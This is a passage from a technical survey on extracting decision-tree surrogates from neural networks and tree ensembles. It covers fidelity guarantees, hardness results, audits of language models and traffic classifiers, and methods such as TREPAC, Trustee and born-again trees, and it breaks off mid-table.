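For the network with the ten warning flags, a learner for uniform inputs may return "refuse everyone". A testable learner given real applicants as examples would have to either decline to answer or return something that does nearly as well as the best tree, so any answer would come with guarantee (b) for those applicants.

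Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, asked how much queries can speed up this task. Their answer uses *refutation*, the problem of deciding whether a set of labeled examples has "structure", meaning some function in the class predicts the labels with error at most η, or is "noise", meaning the labels are coin flips. For parities of k features, this is the yes-or-no version of sparse parity with noise. Earlier work by Vadhan and by Kothari and Livni showed that a fast refutation algorithm yields a fast learner, and vice versa.

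### Answering queries with coin flips

Lange and Qiao use a testable learner with queries to solve refutation without any queries. The difficulty is that someone has to answer the learner's queries, and the examples do not reveal the labels of other inputs. Their solution is to invent a network:

1. For every application x that comes up, flip a coin to set f(x), and store the result so that repeated queries get the same answer.
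2. Keep only the examples whose label equals f(x).
3. Run the learner with some of the kept examples as its random examples, and answer all its queries with f.
4. If the learner refuses to answer, report "structure".
5. If it returns a hypothesis, measure its error on the other kept examples. Report "noise" if the error is near 50%, and "structure" if it is clearly lower.

Suppose the hidden rule is to approve applicants who have a home or a guarantor but not both. With three features, the coin flips might come out like this:

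| Home | Guarantor | Two years in job | Hidden rule | Coin flip f | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse | approve | no |
| no | no | yes | refuse | refuse | yes |
| no | yes | no | approve | approve | yes |
| no | yes | yes | approve | refuse | no |
| yes | no | no | approve | refuse | no |
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve | yes |
| yes | yes | no | refuse | approve | no |
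| yes | yes | yes | refuse | refuse | yes |

A learner that queries all eight applications sees only the coin flips, which are independent of the hidden rule. Its random examples come only from the four kept rows, where the rule always matches f. The rule therefore affects only which applications appear among the random examples, and queries don't reveal that.

In the noise case, each example is kept with probability one half regardless of its features, so the kept examples remain uniform. By completeness, the learner must return a hypothesis. The learner cannot predict coin flips it has not seen, so its error on the other kept examples is near 50%. In the structure case, the kept examples are no longer uniform, and the learner may refuse to answer. If it does answer, soundness requires its hypothesis to have error close to that of the best one. If the original labels contain 10% noise, the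 hidden rule disagrees with f on 10% of the kept examples, so with ε = 0.05 the learner's error is at most about 15%.

When approvals and refusals are not equally common, the construction uses a biased coin and discards some of the matching examples so that the noise case still works. The proof also requires that the learner never queries an application that later appears in the test, which holds as long as the number of examples and queries is far below 2^(n/2).

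The simulation takes little longer than the learner itself. If sparse parity with noise is hard, every testable learner for trees of depth d therefore needs time n^Ω(d), even if it can query the network and only has to answer when the inputs are uniform. The proof uses the hypothesis only to make predictions, so the same bound applies to learners that return something other than a tree. A testable learner that ran substantially faster than n^(0.79d) would also beat the best known algorithm for sparse parity. For 1,000 features and depth 5, n^(0.79d) is about 1,400 times smaller than the running time of exhaustive search, again with all constants set to 1.

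A learner for uniform inputs that has no option to refuse can be fast because its guarantee covers only uniform inputs. On the invented network, it would correctly report that no shallow tree does better than chance on coin-flip applications. An auditor would be wrong to apply this report to her actual examples, which a shallow tree fits perfectly.

### Queries that only measure averages

Lange and Qiao also prove a bound that does not depend on the sparse-parity conjecture. It applies to algorithms that use queries only to estimate averages over large sets of inputs, such as the share of approvals in a group or the influence of a feature. Kushilevitz and Mansour's learner, Gopalan and colleagues' agnostic learner, and Blanc and colleagues' learner that returns a tree all use queries this way.

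For an invented network whose decisions are coin flips, anyone can predict these averages without running it. Flipping any feature changes the decision on almost exactly half of all inputs, so every feature has an influence of ½. The share of approvals is also ½ in every large group. A refutation algorithm can give the learner these values and needs the labeled examples only to compute averages over them. That makes it a *statistical query* algorithm, one that learns about its examples only through approximate averages. Parities are provably hard for such algorithms because two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so each average gives almost no information about most of them.

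A method of this kind must therefore make n^Ω(d) measurements, or measure averages to a precision of about 1/n^Ω(d), to be a testable learner for trees of depth d. This rules out adding a quick check to the three existing learners.

The result does not rule out methods that use individual answers in some other way. Statistical query bounds don't always limit such methods, since Gaussian elimination learns noiseless parities in polynomial time and no statistical query algorithm can. But a testable learner that used individual answers to run in time n^o(d) would refute the sparse-parity conjecture.

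### A testable learner that returns a tree

In July 2026, Bun and colleagues described a testable learner with queries for trees with s leaves. It runs in time (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)) and returns a tree. Earlier testable learners for this class took about as long but returned a polynomial. The new one combines two existing algorithms:

1. It checks whether D differs from the uniform distribution in a way that matters for small trees, and refuses to answer if so.
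2. It runs the learner of Blanc and colleagues on uniform inputs, using queries to label them.
3. It compares the resulting tree's error on D with its error on uniform inputs, and refuses to answer if they differ noticeably.

For the check, the algorithm mixes examples from D, labeled 1, with coin-flip applications, labeled 0. It then uses one of the earlier testable learners to test whether any small tree can separate the two groups. This is much easier than testing for every possible difference, but it takes most of the running time.

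Comparing D directly with the uniform distribution would fail on the invented network. In the table, the hidden rule approves half of the kept applications and half of all eight, so it cannot separate the two groups. Bun and colleagues therefore combine the two distributions according to the network's decisions. In one combination, half of the applications come from those in D that the network approves, and the other half are coin-flip applications that it refuses. The hidden rule approves all of the first half and half of the second, so it approves 75% overall instead of 50%. A small tree can detect that difference, so the algorithm gives no answer.

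A complete tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, so for a fixed ε the running time is n^O(d). This matches Lange and Qiao's lower bound up to the constant in the exponent. Bun and colleagues see no conflict between the two results, because their learner uses queries to obtain a tree rather than to save time.

For shallow trees, exhaustive search is better. With 100 features, eight leaves and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 10^38 steps if all constants are 1, compared with 2 × 10^11 for an exhaustive search at depth 3. Exhaustive search also works for every distribution, so it always returns an answer. The new learner has an advantage only for deep trees with few leaves. For the checklist with 31 leaves and depth 30, the formula gives about 10^46 steps, compared with 10^65 for exhaustive search, though neither is feasible.

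### Settling for a weaker guarantee

An auditor who cannot query the network can still get a tree from a testable learner if she accepts an error of up to 3·opt + ε, where opt is the error of the best small tree. Bun and colleagues first learn any accurate hypothesis from the labeled examples, then run their query learner on this hypothesis instead of the network. Suppose the best small tree disagrees with the network on 4% of applicants. The hypothesis also disagrees with the network on at most about 4%, so it disagrees with the best tree on at most about 8%. The learner finds a tree that is about as close to the hypothesis, so this tree disagrees with the network on at most about 12%. If opt were 20%, the limit would be 60%, which is too high to be useful.

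The weaker guarantee removes the need for queries but does not reduce the running time, and Lange and Qiao's reduction suggests that it cannot reduce it by much. With 10% noise, a learner with a guarantee of 3·opt + ε has an error of at most 30% + ε on a hidden parity, which is easy to distinguish from 50%. The same argument works for any constant factor c if the noise rate is below 1/(2c).

Ruling out a factor that grows with n would require noise rates close to zero, where sparse parity becomes easier, so a faster learner with such a guarantee remains possible. The guarantee would be informative only if some shallow tree matched the network almost perfectly. The auditor can also keep the full guarantee but limit the comparison to shallower trees. For 1,000 features and 200,000 examples, an exhaustive search at depth 2 takes about three minutes and shows how much better than her own tree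 any depth-2 tree could be.

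## Trees extracted from trained networks with a measured guarantee

Researchers usually extract a tree from a real network by growing it greedily, as CART does, rather than searching for the best tree. They then measure how often the tree agrees with the network. This can establish guarantee (a) but not guarantee (b), because the program never examines most other trees.

TREPAN set this pattern in the mid-1990s. A greedy program that works from a fixed dataset runs short of examples as the tree gets deeper. After three questions that each split the data evenly, only 125 of 1,000 applications remain in each group. *X-TREPAN* (2015), which extends the algorithm, explains that when too few examples reach a node, TREPAN queries the network on additional inputs. TREPAN also makes good use of a limited number of questions by always expanding the node that should raise fidelity most.

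*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) notes that TREPAN handles only two-way decisions and that its questions can take the form "do at least M of these N conditions hold?" Asking whether an applicant meets at least two of three conditions replaces five ordinary questions, so a TREPAN tree with 15 questions can be much harder to read than an ordinary tree with 15.

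*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) also generates new inputs for the deeper nodes, and its trees had higher fidelity than CART's on every problem tested. But extra inputs complicate any guarantee. Ozaki and colleagues point out that sampling separately for each leaf changes the distribution of the examples, which the PAC framework doesn't allow for. Their algorithm draws all its examples at the start.

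### A sample size from PAC theory

Ozaki and colleagues audited BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large for gender bias. These language models fill in a missing word. Each test sentence left out the pronoun and gave a birth period, a place and an occupation, as in "[blank] was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer". The label was whether the model preferred "she" or "he". Five periods, nine places and eight occupations give 22 yes-or-no features, but only 360 possible sentences.

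The researchers wanted a tree with an error of at most ε, even if it made up to k mistakes on its training sample. Their formula for the number of examples is

m ≥ (1/ε)·[ln(|H|·(k + 1)·ε^(1−k)/δ) + k] + k,

where |H| is the number of trees considered and δ is the permitted chance of failure. It comes from the union bound: the sample must be large enough that no tree with an error above ε is likely to make as few as k mistakes on it. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives these sample sizes:

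| Questions in the tree | No mistakes | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 124 | 204 | 277 | 349 |
| 6 | 201 | 280 | 353 | 425 |
| 10 | 257 | 336 | 409 | 481 |
| 18 | 321 | 401 | 474 | 546 |

(These figures are from the revised paper. The conference version by Ozaki and colleagues has a different formula and different numbers.)

The algorithm, TREPAC, then builds the tree:

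1. Draw m sentences at random and label them with the language model.
2. Starting at the root, choose the question that best separates the labels.
3. Put each new leaf in a queue if it makes more than its share of the k permitted mistakes, and split the leaves in the queue in turn.
4. Stop when the tree makes at most k mistakes, reaches its limit on questions, or has no leaves left in the queue.

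The researchers extracted 16 trees from each model, one for each entry in the table, and averaged the results of ten runs. Every tree had a training error below 20%. For all four models, a tree without mistakes needed 18 questions, and a tree with at most five mistakes needed 10. The RoBERTa trees made more mistakes than the BERT trees, which the researchers attribute to the larger texts used to train RoBERTa. On a laptop, building a tree took negligible time, and labeling the sentences took between 85 and 510 seconds. Most rules in the trees concerned occupations. "Nurse means she" accounted for half of the most frequent rules, followed by rules that assigned "he" to industrialists, footballers and boxers.

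The guarantee is only that, with 90% confidence, the tree agrees with the model on at least 80% of sentences of this form. A tree could meet it and still disagree with the model on 72 of the 360 sentences. Only 45 of the sentences are about nurses, so the tree could be wrong about the model's answer on every one of them.

In another respect, the guarantee is stronger than the paper states. Ozaki and colleagues assume that some tree matches the model exactly, but their union-bound argument does not depend on this. The assumption only ensures that a tree with few mistakes exists, and the auditor can check on the sample whether the algorithm has found one.

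The calculation also has two weaknesses. First, one step of the proof replaces m with its smallest permitted value on the wrong side of an inequality, so the formula can give too few examples when ε is very small. Exact binomial probabilities still confirm the sample sizes in the table, given the number of trees the researchers assumed. Second, that number, 18^22 or about 4 × 10^27 for 18 questions, is probably too low. Choosing a feature for each question and a shape for the tree gives about 7 × 10^32 trees, although many of them make identical decisions. With this count, the formula requires about 380 examples instead of 321, and fewer than 380 sentences exist.

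An auditor could do better here without the formula. Labeling all 360 sentences takes minutes and gives the exact fidelity of any tree, and even guarantee (c) for sentences of this form. Exhaustive search would then add guarantee (b) by finding the best depth-6 tree. It would take 360 × 22^6, or about 41 billion, steps, which is about 41 seconds at a billion steps per second. If the auditor already has a finished tree, and it agrees with the network on 11 fresh sentences, that is enough to certify 80% fidelity at 90% confidence, because 0.8^11 is below 0.1. The formula is useful when there are too many inputs to list and the auditor wants to build and certify a tree with the same sample.

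### Shortcuts in network security

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a program called Trustee to check models that classify internet traffic. It works with any model that answers queries:

1. Draw a random part of the data, such as 30%, and fit a CART tree to most of it.
2. Test the tree on the rest, and add the examples it gets wrong to the data, labeled with the model's answers.
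3. Repeat these steps, for example 50 times, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
4. Prune it to the k branches that classify the most inputs.
5. Repeat the whole process, for example ten times, and return the tree that agrees most often with the others.

The last step addresses the instability of greedy trees.

Trustee measures fidelity for classifiers with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found. In seven case studies the fidelity was 0.99 or 1.00. However, a person may read a pruned tree rather than the one with that score. The full tree for one model, which detects 13 kinds of attack, had 899 nodes, and the researchers read a version pruned to three branches. For another model, Kitsune, pruning to three branches lowered fidelity from 0.99 to 0.94. These two values are R² (explained below) because Kitsune outputs a number.

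Jacobs and colleagues extracted a tree from a neural network that uses the first 784 bytes of each session to distinguish virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic. The network's developers had reported nearly perfect accuracy. The tree has three questions, each about one byte, and it matched the network on every test case. Those bytes are unrelated to VPN use. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the other recordings had, which shifted their contents, so the byte tested by the first question held a protocol number in those recordings and part of a hardware address in the others.

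The researchers then altered these three bytes in the VPN sessions to look like those of ordinary traffic. The tree would have misclassified every altered session, but the network's F1 score stayed at 0.955. It fell to 0.856 when they altered bytes 32 to 63, and to 0.398 when they altered the first 128. The network could evidently use many other bytes that carried the same accidental information. The tree correctly showed what kind of shortcut the network relied on, but the network did not need the three bytes the tree used.

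Something similar happened with the model that detects 13 kinds of attack, a random forest (an ensemble of trees that vote). One of these attacks, Heartbleed, tricks a server into sending private data from its memory. The pruned tree recognized it by the size of the server's largest packet. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with packets as large as those in the original data, but closed each connection immediately, which the attackers there had never done. The forest missed all 1,000. The tree's rule would presumably have caught them, because it used only packet size.

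In both cases, the tree agreed with the model almost perfectly on the original distribution but diverged from the model after a small change to the inputs. The researchers got a useful hypothesis from each tree about what the model relied on, but they could confirm it only by changing the inputs and running the model again.

### Fidelity by depth

Few recent studies report how fidelity changes with a tree's depth. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) varied the maximum depth of trees that stand in for an optimization program. The explanations stopped improving at a maximum depth of about six, and trees allowed to grow deeper did not reach their limits. The result may not carry over to neural networks, which compute their outputs very differently.

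*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) varied the depth of the network instead. It fitted *local* surrogates, which imitate a network only near one input. The fidelity of ordinary trees leveled off or fell once the network had more than two or three layers. Trees with soft splits, which can send an input partly down both branches, kept a higher fidelity. According to the paper, ordinary trees cannot follow the curved boundaries of deeper networks because they make straight cuts, each on a single feature. If so, a small tree that has to imitate the network on all inputs is unlikely to do better.

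No comparable study of large language models seems to exist. The models that Ozaki and colleagues audited are small by current standards, and the trees describe their behavior on only one sentence pattern. A proper measurement would need a fixed distribution of prompts, human-readable features and a yes-or-no output, and would report the fidelity of the best tree at each depth from 1 up.

The exhaustive search would be feasible. Suppose an auditor writes 100 yes-or-no facts about an applicant into a prompt and asks the model to approve or refuse the loan. For guarantee (b) at depth 3, she needs 207,000 answers, and collecting them would cost more than the search, which then takes a little over three minutes. The harder problem is that most prompts are free text, and nobody has a short list of yes-or-no features that captures what matters in them.

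### What an average can hide

A tree with high fidelity may be wrong about an entire group, as in the example of the self-employed. If the overall error is e and the group's share of applicants is p, the error within the group can be as high as e/p. For instance, a tree with 99% fidelity could disagree with the network on every applicant with a foreign address if those applicants make up 1% of the total. An auditor who knows only the overall fidelity would need it to be at least 99.95% to rule out an error above 5% in a group of that size.

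The attack data that Jacobs and colleagues used is an example of such an imbalance. Its test set ranged from three examples of Heartbleed to 680,000 of another attack. A surrogate that disagreed with the model only on the three Heartbleed examples would still agree with it more than 99.999% of the time. The researchers balanced the training data before extracting the tree, and without that step the Heartbleed branch might never have appeared.

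An auditor can easily measure a known group if she can select its members. A random sample of 18,400 applicants contains only about 184 with a foreign address, which gives a margin of ten percentage points for that group. Running the network on 18,400 members of the group reduces the margin to one point.

If she does not know which group to check, she has to check many at once. With 100 features, the values of two features define 19,800 groups. By the union bound, measuring fidelity to within ten points in all of them takes about 680 members of each, or about 68,000 random applicants if each group makes up 1% of applicants. More complicated groups require more examples and a longer search, because finding a group where the tree and the network disagree is itself a learning problem.

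Some tools report fidelity for each leaf. *ReasonX* (2026) defines the confidence of a surrogate's rule as the estimated probability that the model gives the same answer for inputs at the rule's leaf. Per-leaf fidelity helps only if the disagreements are concentrated in small leaves. If all applicants with a foreign address reach a leaf that receives 20% of applicants, that leaf still has a fidelity of 95%.

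A surrogate that closely matches a network can also miss what makes the network better than a simpler model. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate explained 92% of the variation in the network's predictions (R² = 0.92). Against the actual costs, R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data, and 0.67 for the surrogate. The 8% of variation that the surrogate missed is about as large as the network's advantage over the linear model.

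In a second experiment on house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network only on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top 10%, but the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle range and better in the top 10%. In the bottom 10%, fidelity fell to 0.29.

Eshbaugh's surrogates are linear and predict amounts, but the same problem can arise with a tree that gives yes-or-no answers. Suppose a network predicts repayment correctly for 90% of borrowers and a simple rule does so for 88%. A tree that agrees with the network on 97% of borrowers could be correct for anywhere from 87% to 93%. The auditor cannot tell from fidelity alone whether the tree retains any of the network's improvement over the rule.

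### Agreement on every input

Guarantee (c) would remove the problem of rare groups, because the tree and network would agree on all possible inputs. An auditor can check it one leaf at a time. The path to a leaf fixes the values of a few features, and she has to confirm that the network gives the leaf's answer for every setting of the remaining features. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that this check is *coNP-complete* for neural networks with the common ReLU activation, where each neuron outputs max(0, z) for some weighted sum z. The check is therefore as hard as proving that a 3-SAT formula has no solution.

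Checking whether a tree matches a network on every input can be hard even if the tree has a single leaf. A network can encode any 3-SAT formula with one neuron per clause. For the clause "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", the neuron computes max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which is 1 if the assignment violates the clause and 0 otherwise. The network approves an input if the neurons add up to less than ½, which means that the input satisfies every clause. A single-leaf tree that refuses every input matches this network if and only if the formula has no solution.

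Counting the disagreements exactly is even harder. Barceló and colleagues also proved that counting how many settings of the free features a network approves is *#P-complete*, the counterpart of NP-completeness for counting problems. Computing the exact fidelity of "refuse everyone" on uniform inputs is the same problem. But estimating it to within one percentage point takes only about 18,400 runs, so the difficulty lies in ruling out the last few exceptions.

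These are worst-case results, so a solver may still succeed on a particular network, but it needs the network's weights. An auditor who can only query the network would have to try every setting of the free features, because any untested input could be the exception.

### Born-again trees

For tree ensembles, researchers can go further and construct the smallest tree that agrees with the ensemble on every input. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) do this for random forests. They prove that the problem is NP-hard but solve it exactly for forests of modest size.

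Every question in a forest compares a feature with a threshold. Together, the thresholds divide the space of inputs into a grid of cells, and within a cell the forest always gives the same answer. A tree for the whole forest only has to separate cells with different answers. For a box R made of neighboring cells, the smallest possible depth is

depth(R) = 0 if all cells in R have the same answer;

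depth(R) = 1 + the minimum, over all ways to cut R in two, of the larger depth of the two parts otherwise.

The algorithm stores the result for each box, but ten features with nine thresholds each give 2.5 × 10^17 boxes. Two shortcuts avoid most of them. First, a box needs a tree at least as deep as any smaller box inside it, so the depth found for one bounds the depth of the other. Second, as a cut moves to the right, the left part grows and the right part shrinks, so the best position is where the depths they need cross. Binary search finds that point without trying every threshold.

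Vidal and colleagues tested the method on forests of ten trees, each with a depth of at most three. These are averages over ten runs:

| Dataset | Features | Leaves in the forest | Smallest depth | Time for smallest depth | Fewest leaves | Time for fewest leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTRU2 | 8 | 43 | 6.0 | 0.01 s | 12 | 0.01 s |
| FICO | 17 | 47 | 8.6 | 0.05 s | 39 | 0.23 s |
| COMPAS | 12 | 47 | 8.9 | 0.01 s | 37 | 0.10 s |
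| Pima Diabetes | 8 | 54 | 9.6 | 0.91 s | 170 | 18 s |
| Seeds | 7 | 56 | 10.2 | 0.37 s | 215 | 6 s |
| Breast Cancer | 9 | 61 | 12.5 | 39 s | 890 | 1,381 s |

On three of the six datasets, even the smallest tree that reproduces the forest has well over a hundred leaves, too many for an auditor to read comfortably. Running time grew exponentially with the number of features, while adding trees to the forest had a much weaker effect. A faster version of the algorithm still produces a tree that matches the forest everywhere, but not necessarily the smallest one. It finished in under a minute on a dataset with 50 features. On the six datasets above, its trees were 23% deeper on average than the shallowest possible.

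Much of these trees' size comes from covering inputs that never occur, such as a male patient who is pregnant. When Vidal and colleagues removed every question that had no training example on one side, the minimum-depth trees shrank from 567 leaves to 33 on average. Their accuracy on new data fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%. But the pruned trees no longer have guarantee (c), because they can differ from the forest wherever there was no training example. Vidal and Ferry suggest requiring exact agreement only in regions with plausible inputs. The auditor then has to decide what counts as plausible, and a rare but real applicant could fall outside those regions.

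The method does not carry over directly to neural networks. A network with numeric inputs can combine many features in one weighted sum, so its boundaries are usually slanted, and no grid of thresholds reproduces them. Vidal and colleagues consider it typically impossible to imitate a network exactly.

For tree ensembles, an auditor may not need to see the model. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents TRA, a method that reconstructs the exact decision function of a random forest from queries that return *counterfactual explanations*, which are similar inputs that get a different decision. An ordinary query reveals the decision for only one input. If the explanation is guaranteed to be the nearest input with a different decision, it also shows that every input closer than that gets the same decision as the original. A lender who offers such explanations for a forest would let an auditor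 obtain guarantee (c), but would also let a competitor copy the model.

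## Networks that no shallow tree can match

Suppose the best depth-3 tree an auditor finds agrees with the network on only 56% of applications. Her search may have missed a much better tree. In the decoding construction of Koch, Strassle and Tan, a small tree matches the network perfectly, but if FPT ≠ W[1], no fast algorithm can reliably find one that beats guessing. There may also be no better tree of that depth, in which case more computation won't help, and she needs a deeper tree, other questions or another kind of explanation.

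### Parity and majority

Suppose a network approves an application when an odd number of nine binary features are 1, and each feature is an independent fair coin flip. In a tree of depth 8, every path leaves at least one of the nine features untested, and that feature alone can reverse the decision. Every leaf, and therefore the whole tree, is right exactly half the time. A tree of depth 9 with 512 leaves can match the network on every input.

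Suppose the network approves when at least five of the nine features are 1. The features are interchangeable, so the best tree of depth d tests any d of them and predicts the majority value among them. At depth 3, the three values agree in a quarter of cases, and the tree is then right with probability 57/64. In the other cases they split two to one, and the tree is right with probability 42/64. Its overall accuracy is therefore 71.5%.

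| Depth | Best fidelity, parity of nine | Best fidelity, majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 or 2 | 50% | 63.7% |
| 3 or 4 | 50% | 71.5% |
| 5 or 6 | 50% | 78.5% |
| 7 or 8 | 50% | 86.3% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

For majority, the second question does not improve fidelity, because its answer either agrees with the first or produces a tie. With 99 features instead of nine, the best depth-3 tree reaches only 56% fidelity, and reaching 90% requires about 90 questions.

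At depth 3, exhaustive search can tell the auditor which failure she faces. For deeper trees, she can sometimes rule out a good match without any search. The pruning lemma of Blanc and colleagues implies that on uniform inputs

error(T) ≥ b − ½·Δ·I,

where b is the share of the network's rarer decision, Δ is the average number of questions T asks, and I is the largest influence of any feature (the probability that flipping it changes the decision). For the majority of 99 features, b is 0.5 and I is 0.08, so each question raises fidelity by at most four percentage points. Any tree with 90% fidelity must ask at least ten questions on average. O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues, in *Every decision tree has an influential variable*, proved the corresponding bound for exact trees whenever the features are independent, even if they are not fair coin flips. But the method fails for parity, where every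 feature has influence 1 and the bound falls to zero after one question.

*Reconstructing Decision Trees* describes a more general test for uniform inputs. It accepts networks within ε of some tree with s leaves and rejects networks that are much further than ε from every tree with s^O((log s)²/ε³) leaves. For eight leaves and ε = 0.1, with all constants set to 1, the larger size is 8^9000. A tree with 2^100 leaves can already match any network on 100 features, so no network meets the condition for rejection. The paper also proves that a polynomial-time test that used the same size for both conditions would give a polynomial-time algorithm for learning small trees with queries on uniform inputs. Nobody has found such an algorithm, so telling the two failures apart precisely may be about as hard as finding the tree.

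### Which depths are possible

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, asked how deep a tree must be for a given accuracy if the distribution can be anything. Their trees take their questions from a class H of simple splits, such as all thresholds on a single feature. They define two properties of a network f:

- f is *approximable* by H if, for every distribution and every ε > 0, some finite tree with questions from H has error at most ε.
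- f is *interpretable* by H if one function r(ε) also limits the depth. For every distribution, some tree of depth at most r(ε) must have error at most ε, once ε is small enough.

One might expect many kinds of interpretable network, with depths that grow like log(1/ε), 1/ε or faster. Bressan and colleagues proved that none of these occurs when H has finite VC dimension. Exactly one of the following holds:

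1. f is not approximable by H.
2. f is approximable but not interpretable, so no function r limits the depth.
3. Some fixed depth κ, which depends only on f and H, is enough for every distribution and every ε.

In their example, a network accepts a pair of sensor readings (x, y) if the point lies in the disk of radius 1 around the origin. If H contains only thresholds on x, no tree can distinguish (0, 0), which the network accepts, from (0, 2), which it rejects. Every tree therefore has an error of 50% on a distribution that produces each of these points half the time, which is case 1.

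If H contains every straight line, a deep enough tree can approximate the disk as closely as desired by cutting out a polygon. But a tree of fixed depth has a fixed number of straight cuts. If a distribution puts half its points just inside the circle and half just outside, the tree's fidelity falls toward 50% as the points move closer to the circle (case 2).

Now suppose that no reading lies between distance 1 and 1.1. A regular octagon around the unit circle has its corners at distance 1.08, so it separates the accepted points from the rest. Three questions, each about a line through the center, determine which of the octagon's eight sectors contains the point. A fourth determines whether the point is inside or outside the octagon's edge in that sector. A tree of depth 4 is therefore perfect for every such distribution, which is case 3. If the gap were only 1%, a polygon with 32 sides and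 six questions would be enough.

The proof starts from a modest target, such as 60% fidelity, and asks whether some depth d reaches it under every distribution.

Suppose that for every depth, there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth have error above 0.4. Let r(ε) be any proposed limit on the depth needed for error ε. We choose a sequence of these distributions, the nth for depth r(0.4/2^n), and mix them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A tree with error at most 0.4/2^n on the mixture has error at most 0.4 on the nth distribution, so it must be deeper than r(0.4/2^n). Therefore no limit r works, and f is not interpretable.

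Suppose instead that some depth d always reaches 60%. Given any finite set of inputs, let one player pick a tree of depth d and the other pick an input. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the first player can choose trees at random so that every input has at least a 60% chance of a correct answer. A majority vote among enough of these trees is correct on every input in the set, and because the VC dimension is finite, the number of trees needed does not depend on the number of inputs. The vote can be turned into one tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, which gives a depth of d times the number of trees. A smaller ε requires a larger set of inputs to represent the distribution, but no extra depth.

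The target could just as well have been 51%, so for any network in case 2 and any depth, there is a distribution on which no tree of that depth reaches even 51%.

In case 3, the constant can still be too large to help. For example, a vote among 100 trees of depth 3 becomes a single tree of depth 300. With 100 yes-or-no features, every network belongs to case 3, including parity, because a tree of depth 100 can test every feature. The theorem is therefore informative mainly for numeric features, and it does not address how hard it is to find the trees. For classes of infinite VC dimension, Bressan and colleagues proved that depth of order log(1/ε) is enough for every interpretable network, but they left open whether constant depth is enough.

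### Questions about several features

Suppose a bank's network rejects applicants whose debt exceeds their income, with both scaled from 0 to 1. A tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase. If applicants are spread evenly, a tree of depth 3 achieves 93.75% fidelity, and each additional level halves the error. If they cluster near the diagonal, fidelity falls toward 50%.

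One question, "is debt greater than income?", describes the network exactly. This is a *halfspace*, or oblique split, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The majority of 99 features is also a single halfspace. Parity also becomes much easier, because a tree can test whether at least five of the nine features are 1 and then keep halving the range of possible counts, which takes four questions instead of nine. *Optimizing High-Dimensional Oblique Splits* (2025) similarly finds that splits on more features can capture exclusive-ors of more features, but that the number of candidate splits can become prohibitively large.

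*Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (He, 2025) counts these candidates. With N examples and D numeric features, there are about N·D different thresholds on single features. An oblique split can pass through any D of the examples, which gives on the order of N^D splits. For 1,000 examples and five features, there are about 5,000 thresholds and 8 trillion oblique splits. At a billion steps a second, trying every oblique split on every example would take 95 days for each question in the tree.

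The program by He avoids some of this work and can examine about a million two-question trees in ten seconds on a graphics processor. Its accuracy gains vary by dataset. On a dataset of 72 births, its trees with two oblique questions had a test accuracy of 85.3%, compared with 57.3% for ConTree's optimal depth-2 trees. On the Ecoli dataset, its trees had a test accuracy of 77.6%, compared with 80.6% for ConTree's.

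Faster algorithms exist in the realizable case, where linear programming finds a halfspace that fits every example, but an auditor can't assume a perfect fit. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) shows that, if certain lattice problems are hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee noticeably better results than guessing on all distributions, even when some halfspace is almost perfect. This holds whatever form the algorithm's output takes. For inputs with independent, normally distributed features, the time needed is still n raised to a power that grows almost as fast as 1/ε². Allowing richer questions can therefore make a matching tree possible where none existed before, but that tree can be hard to find even at depth 1.

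They can also make the tree harder to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that oblique trees need fewer questions but that each question is harder to interpret, especially when it involves many features. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) notes that several existing methods compromise by limiting each split to two features. An auditor can then draw every question as a line on a plot. If questions were unrestricted, a single one could compute the network's own output, giving a tree of depth 1 that matches the network perfectly but explains nothing about it.

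### Following one path

A tree can be too large to read even if it is not very deep. A complete tree of depth 20 has about a million leaves, but classifying an application takes only 20 questions. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) describes an algorithm that computes the path for one application without writing down the rest of the tree.

The path gives a *certificate*, a set of features that almost determines the decision. Formally, a set C of at most k features is a size-k, ε-error certificate for an application x if

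Pr[f(y) ≠ f(x), given that y agrees with x on C] ≤ ε,

where y is uniformly random. For the loan tree from the beginning, "no missed payment" and "low debt" form a certificate of size 2 with no error.

The algorithm chooses questions by *noise sensitivity*, the probability that the decision changes when each feature has a small probability p of being redrawn at random. A feature's score is the average drop in noise sensitivity once its value is known.

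1. Start with no features fixed.
2. Estimate the score of every remaining feature by running the network on random applications and noisy copies of them.
3. Add the feature with the highest score to C, and fix it at its value in x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until C has k features.
5. Run the network on random applications that agree with x on C. Return C if its error is at most ε, and otherwise return nothing.

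Suppose a network with 100 features approves applicants who have low debt and either a home or a guarantor, but not both. The auditor wants to explain the approval of someone with low debt, a home and no guarantor. With p = 0.1, the scores are:

| Features fixed so far | Debt | Home | Guarantor | Any other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0 |
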